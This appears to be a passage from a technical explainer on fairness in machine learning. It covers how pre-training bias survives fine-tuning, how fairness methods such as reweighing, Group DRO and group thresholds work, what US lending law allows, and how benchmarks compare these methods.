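1. Add a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and leave the labels alone.
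2. Train one network on the altered collection and another on the original.
3. Fine-tune both on a new task whose images contain no yellow squares.
4. Add the square to test images that the network classifies correctly, and count how often the answer becomes wrong.

The square caused more errors in networks whose pre-training images had included it. The effect was largest when the researchers froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, which takes less computation and data. It was smaller when they retrained the whole network, and most other network designs they tried were then more resistant.

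The mathematics of a simple linear model explains why clean data may not remove a bias. Let w be the model's weights, x a training image, y its label and v the change that the square makes to an image. For one image, the gradient that training follows is

(σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ converts a score into a probability. Every update is thus a multiple of some training image. If none of the new images has any component along v, so that x · v = 0 for all of them, then w · v never changes, and w · v is exactly how strongly the model responds to the square. The new data contain nothing that would correct it.

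A developer who knows about an inherited bias can add data to counteract it. Salman and colleagues added yellow squares to the new training images at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they froze the earlier layers.

Researchers also tested a more realistic bias by pre-training a network to tell old faces from young ones. The old faces were 4,000 men and 1,000 women, and the young faces were 1,000 men and 4,000 women, so the network learned to associate being male with being old. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces divided equally by age and sex. Even when they retrained every layer, it remained more sensitive to sex than a network with balanced pre-training.

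### Changing the new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pre-trained one network to classify faces as male or female, and others on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 faces to detect 11 attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes. The gendered network ended up more biased than the others on four attributes, but no more biased on the other seven. Pre-training mattered more when the attribute was closely correlated with sex, when it was harder to see than a person's sex, and when there were few images for fine-tuning. The difference disappeared with enough images, around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

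In the test set, women were 20% of the people with eye bags, and the popular pre-trained model MoCo wrongly detected eye bags on men far more often than on women. The table shows what happened when the researchers then raised women's share of the fine-tuning images without changing the test set.

| Women's share of faces with eye bags in fine-tuning | AUC | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
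| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Giving more weight to existing images, without collecting new ones, achieved some of the same improvement. With weighting equivalent to 40%, the gap was 0.17.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks on 128 photographs to recognise household objects from around the world. When 10% of the photographs were globally diverse, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, whose pictures mostly come from richer regions, got 8.4% right, against 13.1% for one with more varied pre-training. Raising that share to 20% increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. The researchers compared this with the other network's score at 10%, so the result shows that better fine-tuning data can make up for poor pre-training, but not that pre-training no longer matters.

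Wang and Russakovsky always retrained the whole network, and they attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. This explains the yellow squares well but not the faces, where bias survived full retraining on balanced data. A more likely reason there is that the network performed the same task before and after fine-tuning, so it was already using an association between men and old age to judge age.

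### Language models and job titles

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied a task closer to recruitment. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons, with gender inferred from the original pronouns. An employer who used such a model to search for surgeons would overlook a larger share of the women than of the men.

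The researchers first measured RoBERTa's own bias by how strongly it linked "he" or "she" to each job in sentences such as "she is a nurse". Before fine-tuning, they then removed gender associations from the model's representation of words, added random noise, or discarded the pre-training. None of these changes had much effect on the final gaps. Even a network with no pre-training learned nearly the same bias from the biographies. In a statistical analysis, a 10% rise in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. A reduction in RoBERTa's original bias about as large as the one achieved for nurses by removing gender associations was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

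Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, but the gaps barely changed. They suggest that this is because balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording, which can still differ between male and female surgeons.

Pre-training did matter in a second task. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, after deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay". The model still treated such terms much as before, and it classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic. A network without pre-training lost the pattern when the comments were removed. As in the yellow square example, fine-tuning could not correct an association that never came up in the new data.

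Whether a pre-trained model's bias survives fine-tuning depends a good deal on the new data. If they carry the same bias, as the biographies did, the pre-trained model hardly matters. If they contain no information about it, the old bias can remain. Data that contradict the bias can remove much of it, provided the developer retrains the whole network, though the results with balanced faces and biographies show that equal numbers may not be enough. Correcting a model before fine-tuning can also work. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) added an extra round of training to reduce bias, and the improvement carried over to later tasks. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, because the extra round is a form of fine-tuning.

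### Medical foundation models

A hospital can't always retrain the whole network. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a foundation model, a large pre-trained model intended for many tasks. Its developers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users could send it an image and receive a list of features, but they had to leave its layers frozen.

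The researchers trained three disease detectors on these features and compared them with an ordinary network that they could train in full. They used the same Stanford X-rays for both and balanced the test images by race, age and disease. The features that captured disease differed between sexes and racial groups in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary network.

The researchers measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Compared with each detector's average, the detectors built on the foundation model did 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. The ordinary network had smaller gaps and was more accurate overall. The test groups were balanced, so the patient mix is a less likely explanation for these gaps than for those in the 2021 study. But nobody outside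 the developer could retrain the foundation model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from its pre-training and how much from freezing it.

Newer models that learn from images and text together also have gaps between groups of patients. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that one model's underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The mix of diseases is likely to differ most between age groups, so the objection about patient mix is especially strong here.

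### Labels and images made by other models

Bias can also pass from one model to another through training data. This has already happened with chest X-rays, because most of the labels used in research came from programs that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. Bernhardt and colleagues note that one such program, CheXpert, had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when checked against radiologists. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that nobody had examined how well such programs work for different groups.

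Random labelling errors mostly blur the results, but errors that are more common in one group do more damage. Suppose a program misses 5% of the diseases in one group's reports and 15% in another's, perhaps because doctors describe them differently. In the data used to train the network, ill patients in the second group will be labelled "healthy" three times as often as those in the first. A test set labelled by the same program won't reveal the problem.

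The foundation model that Glocker and colleagues examined also learned from labels that a program had extracted from reports. A hospital that builds on it could therefore inherit errors from the doctors who wrote the reports, the program and the model itself, and would have no direct way to inspect any of the three.

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports that artificial data from generative models can make medical classifiers fairer when new patients differ from those in the training set. A developer with few images of a group could use such a model to produce more. But the model has to learn what disease looks like in that group from existing images, and if there are only a few, the images it produces may enlarge the dataset without adding much information. A fair test would use real patients from the group whose diagnoses doctors have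 confirmed.

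## How fairness algorithms work

Fairness algorithms can act at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing adjusts the model's predictions after training (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*). The stage determines who can use a method. For example, a hospital that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but it may be able to change its decision threshold.

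The 200 loan applicants from the earlier example can serve as training data. Group A has 60 people who repay and 40 who default, and group B has 40 who repay and 60 who default.

### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight that depends on its group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

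The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Half the applicants belong to group A and half of all applicants repay, so a quarter would be repayers in group A if group and repayment were unrelated. The actual share is 60 out of 200, or 0.30, so each of these repayers gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83.

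| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, defaults | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, repays | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, defaults | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

Training then proceeds as usual, except that the program multiplies each example's error by that example's weight. A mistake about a good borrower in group B counts 1.5 times as much as one about a good borrower in group A.

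The method is meant to achieve demographic parity but doesn't guarantee it. Income and other inputs still differ between the groups, so the model's approval rates may differ too.

Reweighting makes most sense when the labels record biased decisions. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior posts, and the weights offset some of that favouritism. If the label is actual repayment, however, the weights make it look as if half the borrowers in group B repay, when only 40% do. A lender that trusted the resulting probabilities would underestimate its losses in that group.

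Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which changes the labels themselves. The number of pairs to change is the gap in base rates times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of people: 0.20 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10. The program would relabel ten defaulters in group B as repayers and ten repayers in group A as defaulters, picking the people who are hardest for a preliminary model to classify. For learning programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some examples and drop others until each row of the table has 50.

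Weighting training examples can have little effect on a deep network. If the network is flexible enough to fit every training example, its error on each is close to zero, and multiplying that error by a weight such as 1.25 leaves it close to zero. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which weighting hardly changed neural networks unless the researchers also kept them from fitting the data so closely.

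### Putting a price on unequal treatment

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write fairness as a condition that the model must satisfy. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimise error(Q) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

Here Q is a collection of models, each with a probability of deciding a case, and ε is the permitted deviation. The original loan model approves 62% of group A, 40% of group B and 51% overall, so each group deviates from the overall rate by 0.11. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, points out that two groups can differ from each other by up to 2ε because the rule compares each group with the overall rate.

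The algorithm replaces the condition with prices:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ (vₖ(Q) − ε)

Each vₖ is the amount by which one group's approval rate lies above, or below, the overall rate, and λₖ is the price of that deviation. The procedure resembles a game in which one player sets prices and the other trains models:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
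3. Raise the cost of approving people in a group with too many approvals, and lower it in a group with too few.
4. Train a new model with these costs.
5. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing course, and keep all the models.

Suppose the fairness adjustment adds 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracts 0.2 in group B, while any mistake adds 1. For a good borrower in group A, the penalty is 1 for refusal and 0.2 for approval, so the right decision lowers it by 0.8. For a good borrower in group B, the right decision lowers it by 1.2. For defaulters, the reductions are 1.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The program can use these reductions as weights, which have the same two-to-three ratio as the reweighing weights. Kamiran and Calders calculate their weights once, from the data, whereas Agarwal and colleagues check the gap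 in each new model and keep adjusting theirs.

The finished system picks one of its models at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. A lender who wants a single model can instead try a range of penalties for unfairness and choose the best result. With two groups, the lender has to search over one penalty for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, these rise to three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

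The method can target demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, but not calibration, because calibration is measured among people who received a particular prediction and the method requires groups that don't depend on the predictions. It uses group data only in training. Its guarantees assume that the learning program finds the best possible model for each set of weights, which nobody can ensure for a deep network, and each round requires retraining the network. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and decision trees.

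Developers of deep networks more often add a penalty to the ordinary loss. For equalized odds, Cherepanova and colleagues use

loss + α × (false positive gap + false negative gap)

where α sets how much fairness counts, and the network's probabilities replace its yes-or-no decisions so that training can adjust them smoothly.

The formula printed in their paper calculates each gap by dividing by the number of people in a group, rather than by only the number who default or repay. The original loan model wrongly approves 8 of the 100 people in group A and 12 of the 100 in group B, so the formula gives a false positive gap of 0.04, even though the actual false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups. When base rates differ, this penalty can push a model away from equalized odds.

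### A second network that guesses the group

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two networks against each other. The predictor outputs a score for an outcome such as repayment, and the adversary predicts the applicant's group from that score. If even a good adversary predicts no better with the score than without it, the score is unrelated to group membership, a condition called demographic parity.

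For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so training penalizes the predictor only if its score reveals something about the group that the label doesn't. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people who qualify.

Write L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's. The adversary tries to minimise L_A, while the predictor tries, roughly, to minimise L_P − αL_A. At each step the predictor's weights move against

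∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The first term improves the predictions. The middle term is the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, and subtracting it removes any part of the step that would help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder.

In a small experiment in the paper, the predictor had two inputs. One, r, was the person's group, 0 or 1. The other, u, was a noisy measurement that averaged one point higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression scored people by about 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial training, the formula was about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The model had learned to reach parity by subtracting group 1's average advantage from the score of everyone in that group.

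The adversary needs group data during training and is not used in later decisions. The predictor may have the group as an input, as in this experiment, but doesn't have to. The main risk is that a badly trained adversary may fail even when the scores still differ between groups, so a developer also has to measure the gaps directly.

### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of the average loss, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

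minimise over θ the maximum over g of (average loss in group g)

where θ stands for the network's weights. They call this group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Their groups combine a trait with a label, which gives four in the loan example. The original model is wrong about 10% of repayers in group A, 30% of repayers in group B, and 20% of defaulters in each. Group DRO would concentrate on the repayers in group B.

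The program changes the weights gradually, starting with the same weight for every group. When it processes an example, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. In a simplified example where the losses are the error rates, η is 1 and all four groups are updated at once, the weight on repayers in group B rises from 0.25 to 0.28, and the weight on repayers in group A falls to 0.23.

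Group DRO minimizes the error of the worst-off group and doesn't directly target the gaps between groups. By this standard, a model with error rates of 5%, 15%, 15% and 15% is as good as one with 15% everywhere, even if the 5% produces a gap of 0.10 in true positive rates. One advantage over penalizing the gap is that group DRO doesn't reward a network for shrinking it by making more mistakes about the better-off group.

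Group DRO, like reweighing, can fail with deep networks because they can fit the training data almost perfectly. In one test, networks learned to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by sex and hair colour. Both ordinary training and Group DRO fitted every group in the training images almost perfectly, so Group DRO had no worst group left to improve, and each method classified only 41% of the worst group correctly in new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stop training early or add a strong penalty on large weights, so that the groups' training losses stay above zero. They can also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This adds ten times as much to the loss of a group of 100 as to that of a group of 10,000, because the network is more likely to memorise a small group than to learn from it. Group DRO needs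 group labels during training but not for later decisions.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Hardt and colleagues leave the model alone and change how its score becomes a decision:

Ŷ = 1 if R > t_G, and 0 otherwise

The threshold t_G now depends on the applicant's group. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender chooses a true positive rate and then finds, for each group, the threshold that produces that rate.

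In the loan example, the lender could lower group B's threshold until it approves 36 of the 40 good borrowers instead of 28. The true positive rate is then 0.90 in both groups. But the lender would also approve more people who will default. If it approves 18 of the 60 defaulters instead of 12, group B's false positive rate rises to 0.30, which is 0.10 higher than group A's.

| | Original model | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
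|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved, A | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Good borrowers approved, B | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Defaulters approved, A | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Defaulters approved, B | 12 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| True positive gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive gap | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Correct decisions | 162 | 164 | 160 |

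Closing the first gap slightly improves accuracy, because the lender approves eight more borrowers who repay and six more who default. The lender may still lose money, since a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns.

Equalized odds is harder to reach because the score predicts repayment less well in group B. At the thresholds in the example, the lender can't match group A's true positive rate of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.20 in group B, so it can only equalize the rates by making less accurate decisions about group A. One way is to randomly approve about 13% of the 38 people in group A whom the model refused and randomly refuse about 1% of the 62 it approved. On average, group A's approvals then include 54 good borrowers and 12 defaulters, which closes both gaps but doesn't help anyone in group B.

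Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a lender whose results now depend on the group it predicts worst has a reason to collect better information about that group. When they work from a score, they randomise between two thresholds. People above both get the loan, people below both don't, and those in between get it with a fixed probability. Equal opportunity normally needs no randomness, because one threshold per group is enough.

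The method doesn't require retraining the model, so it works on a deep network whose internals the user can't access. The user needs the score, group and outcome for a sample of past cases to set the thresholds, and must know each new applicant's group to apply them.

### Retraining the last layer

A developer with access to the network can replace its last layer and keep the rest. In the earlier X-ray example, this would remove the bias by changing the score from 2a + b to a + b.

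Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned the right features too. The researchers used photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. An ordinary network got 73.8% right in its worst group, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, which showed that it could recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight.

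One method is to train the network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small set of fresh examples with equal numbers from each combination of trait and label. This amounts to a logistic regression on the stored features and takes minutes. Only the small set needs group labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that on two standard datasets, balancing the labels alone, with no group data, worked nearly as well.

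Like Group DRO, the method aims at accuracy in the worst group. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, add a fairness penalty, such as one for equalized odds, when they fine-tune the last layer. They reason that a single layer has too few weights to memorise the training examples and so appear fair only on those examples. Cherepanova and colleagues had found that whole networks do this.

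A new last layer can only use features that the frozen layers pass on. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, so they retrain on features from every layer. The same limit may explain why Salman and colleagues, in the yellow-square experiments, could not remove a planted bias while the earlier layers stayed frozen. Their networks had learned one task and were being adapted to another, so the frozen features may not have suited the new task well enough for the networks to work without relying on the square.

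If nobody can change the model at all, it may still be possible to change its inputs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, train a generator to make slight changes to photographs of faces before a finished model receives them. A second network tries to read the person's sex from the model's internal features. The generator minimises

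−L_D − αH + βL_T

where L_D is the second network's loss, H is how uncertain its guess is, and L_T is the finished model's loss on its real task. Without H, the generator could succeed by making women look like men to the model, and the second network could then simply reverse its guesses. The technique is an adversarial perturbation put to a helpful purpose. It requires group labels only while the generator is training.

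### What US law allows

US law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected trait. The more directly a method uses group data, the greater the risk of disparate treatment.

| Method | What it targets | When it needs group data |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity | Training |
| Reductions | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Training |
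| Adversarial debiasing | The same three | Training; sometimes also each decision |
| Group DRO | Loss in the worst-off group | Training |
| Last-layer retraining | Accuracy in the worst-off group, or a chosen gap | A small retraining set |
| Altered inputs | Demographic parity or equalized odds | Training the generator |
| Group thresholds | Any of the three gaps | Setting the thresholds, and each decision |

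Group thresholds are the clearest problem because they can give two applicants with the same score different answers when one is Black and the other White. In hiring, Title VII has expressly forbidden different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests since 1991. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination by race, sex and age, among other traits. The law seems less settled in medicine. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes, but doctors already use different normal ranges for men and women in some blood tests, so a separate threshold for each sex might be defensible too.

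It is much less clear whether the law restricts methods that use group data only in training. The finished model can treat everyone with the same inputs alike, but the developer has deliberately shaped it with race or sex in mind. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a model with the group as an input may learn to score people lower because of it. Leaving the group out of the inputs prevents that explicit use, but not the use of proxies.

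Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test for discrimination. Many lenders keep race and sex data away from the people who build their models, and a separate team does the testing. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis that found the problem. One lender lets its modellers run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect tune the model to the hidden data.

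Black and colleagues take no position on whether the lenders are right about the law, but the lenders' fear affects which methods they use. Interviewees said that some firms kept to older techniques because regulators had not fully approved many of the methods that researchers recommend.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders prefer the alternative of building several models without group data and then comparing the models' gaps between groups. This works because models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often produce many equally accurate models and pick one with less disparate impact.

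Suppose a second loan model approves 52 good borrowers and 8 defaulters in group A, and 32 good borrowers and 14 defaulters in group B. It makes 162 correct decisions, as many as the original, so a lender who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model. But the gap in true positive rates falls from 0.20 to 0.07, and the ratio of approval rates rises from 0.65 to 0.77.

Most of the lenders' staff whom Black and colleagues asked about this said they mainly remove one input at a time, retrain the model, and check whether the gap shrinks. This takes little effort, but it can miss inputs that act as a proxy only in combination, and it doesn't suit networks that read X-rays, which have no individual input worth removing. A few firms train thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. With so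 many candidates, the chosen model will probably look fair partly by luck, so the lender should measure its gap again on new applicants.

It is harder to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on this, and the interviews suggest that such disputes are common. Some modellers rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate. One interviewee found this inconsistent, since the same firms let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Executives can also reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Such criticism of how firms apply the method is fair, but a small loss of accuracy can be expensive on a large loan book, and regulators never specified how much was acceptable.

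One lender instead tested a model by comparing the default rate it predicted for each group with that group's past default rate, and considered the model low-risk if the two matched. The health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a similar test despite its racial bias.

A claimant in a disparate-impact case can also win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases, so companies should have a duty to look for it. The premise may be too strong for a simple model with few inputs and little room to vary, but it's plausible for deep networks, which developers can train in many different ways.

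Lenders now have less reason to search. The federal change proposed in November 2025 became final in April 2026 as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removes every reference to disparate impact from the regulation, but courts might not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact.

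The rule also restricts one of the few lawful ways to consider group membership openly. The Act lets lenders set up special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the rule practically ends those run by for-profit lenders.

In the interviews, which took place before the rule was final, participants said that regular inspections by regulators, much more than lawsuits, made their firms test models and look for fairer ones. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". If that is typical, many lenders may stop looking for fairer models even if the courts decide that the law still requires fair results.

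## Comparisons of fairness algorithms

Researchers who propose a fairness algorithm usually test it themselves, on data they chose and against competing methods they may have tuned less carefully. Benchmarks run many methods on the same data under the same rules. In most benchmarks of deep networks published since 2021, few fairness algorithms reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. On tabular data, such as census records, one of the simplest corrections, setting a separate threshold for each group, has done at least as well as the alternatives.

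### Fair in training, unfair in testing

In an early study from 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues found that a fairness penalty can widen the gap between men and women on new images. They trained networks to detect five conditions on Stanford chest X-rays, with and without penalties for treating the sexes unequally. They measured the gap in AUC, or how well the scores separated patients with a condition from those without it. The networks fitted the training images so closely that the penalties had almost nothing to correct, and the average gap there was at most 0.004 with or without a penalty. On test images, the gap was 0.047 after ordinary training and 0.087 with an equalized-odds penalty.

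The test set has only 234 images, so that increase is weak evidence that the equalized-odds penalty widened the gap. On roughly 45,000 other images that the networks had not trained on, the gap was 0.007 both with and without the penalty, so the penalty probably had very little effect.

An experiment with face recognition is more convincing. The researchers changed the training so that the network would separate women's faces more sharply. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people the network had trained on, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people it had not trained on.

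### Medical images

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including resampling, adversarial training and Group DRO. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, among them X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They ranked the methods by overall AUC, by AUC in the worst-served group and by the gap between groups. None of the alternatives did significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures.

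This test could miss a method's modest benefit because it compares eleven methods at once and uses only their ranks. SWAD, the method with the best ranks for overall and worst-group AUC, averages a network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use group labels.

How developers choose their final model made more difference. They normally train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall score. When Zong and colleagues instead favoured the version with the best AUC in the worst-served group, that group's results improved significantly and overall AUC did not fall significantly. This takes almost no extra computation, because the developer has already trained the versions, but it requires group labels for the images used to compare them.

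Zong and colleagues used a small network design, and newer benchmarks cover more kinds of model. *FairMedFM* (2024) extends the medical comparison to 20 foundation models and six fairness algorithms. The most thorough recent test on images is by Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They ran 13 methods on seven collections, two of which show skin conditions, and tuned every method separately for each collection. They also asked whether a method harms anyone:

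error of the new model in group g ≤ error of the ordinary model in group g, for every group g

Their results cover 90 combinations of method and dataset. Compared with ordinary training, both groups did better in 29 combinations and both did worse in 39. In the other 22, one group did better and the other did worse.

RandAugment accounts for seven of the 29 successes. It distorts the training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and its inventors meant it to improve accuracy, not fairness. Tan and colleagues recommend trying such distortions before any specialised fairness algorithm. But on five of the seven collections, their averages show a slightly larger gap between groups with RandAugment than with ordinary training. RandAugment seems a sensible first step for a hospital that wants better results for everyone, but not a dependable way to close the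 gap between groups.

The table shows AUC for some of the methods on the two skin collections. One collection is used to compare light and dark skin, and the other to compare younger and older patients.

| Method | Skin tone: worse-served group | Skin tone: gap | Age: worse-served group | Age: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.884 | 0.029 | 0.847 | 0.041 |
| RandAugment | 0.902 | 0.025 | 0.847 | 0.050 |
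| Bias Mimicking (a form of resampling) | 0.899 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.030 |
| Group DRO | 0.901 | 0.019 | 0.840 | 0.050 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.885 | 0.018 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.825 | 0.053 |

Group DRO narrowed the gap by skin tone but widened the gap by age. Bias Mimicking looks good for both skin tone and age, but it worsened results for both groups on three of the five other datasets. A hospital therefore can't rely on someone else's results to choose a method, even for the same kind of image.

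Larger models don't solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures. As LLaVA grew from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68% to 71%, but its average gap between groups widened from 3.9 to 7.3 points. They did not report results for these models on the skin images, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Tables of data

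Fairness algorithms are easier to control on tables of data. In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) compared methods that act during training, running 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, mostly tables and photographs of faces. With most methods, giving more weight to fairness reliably shrank the gap between groups and lowered accuracy somewhat. HSIC, which penalizes any statistical dependence between predictions and group, gave the best compromise on tables but did less well on images. Turning up the fairness setting of adversarial debiasing did not reliably make the model fairer.

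Han and colleagues left out methods that adjust a finished model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers had underrated the simplest of these, group thresholds. Earlier comparisons often gave the rival method a more accurate model to start from. They also made the thresholds equalise error rates exactly, while allowing the rival to leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt removed both advantages as follows:

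1. Train 1,000 models on a dataset, using 20 combinations of learning program and fairness method with 50 settings each.
2. Take each model's scores and find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing".
3. Keep the scores of whichever model is now the most accurate.
4. Reset the thresholds on those scores to allow an equalized-odds gap of at most r, and repeat for many values of r.
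5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

They trained 11,000 models on six datasets with up to 2.3 million people. At every size of gap, the most accurate model with new thresholds matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error. This is probably because the best scores already contained nearly all the information in the table, so more elaborate methods could add little. Agarwal and colleagues' method of repeated retraining, one of the two best alternatives, also took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

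Fairness methods can still be useful during training. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where a network's scores for a poorly represented group may be far from the best possible. The law may also bar a lender or employer from using group thresholds at all.

### Fairness at a new hospital

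Most benchmarks test a model on data from the place where it was trained. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) is the main study of how models perform on data from elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released an earlier version as *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*.

Researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or "no finding". They corrected for age, race, sex, or sex and race combined. They used ordinary training and five alternatives, and ran each method with 12 settings and three random starts. They defined fairness as an equal chance across groups of having a disease missed.

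Yang and colleagues found that some corrections worked when models were tested on data from the same source as their training data. A standard model for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-percentage-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and an adversarial method called DANN could close this gap with similar overall AUC. These results look better than those of Zong and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. Raising every score in one group by the same amount changes how many of its cases the model misses at a given threshold, but leaves the AUC within that group the same. Yang and colleagues also highlighted the best of many models, whereas Zong and colleagues compared average ranks.

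The corrections had a drawback even in Boston. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so the same score corresponded to different actual probabilities in different groups.

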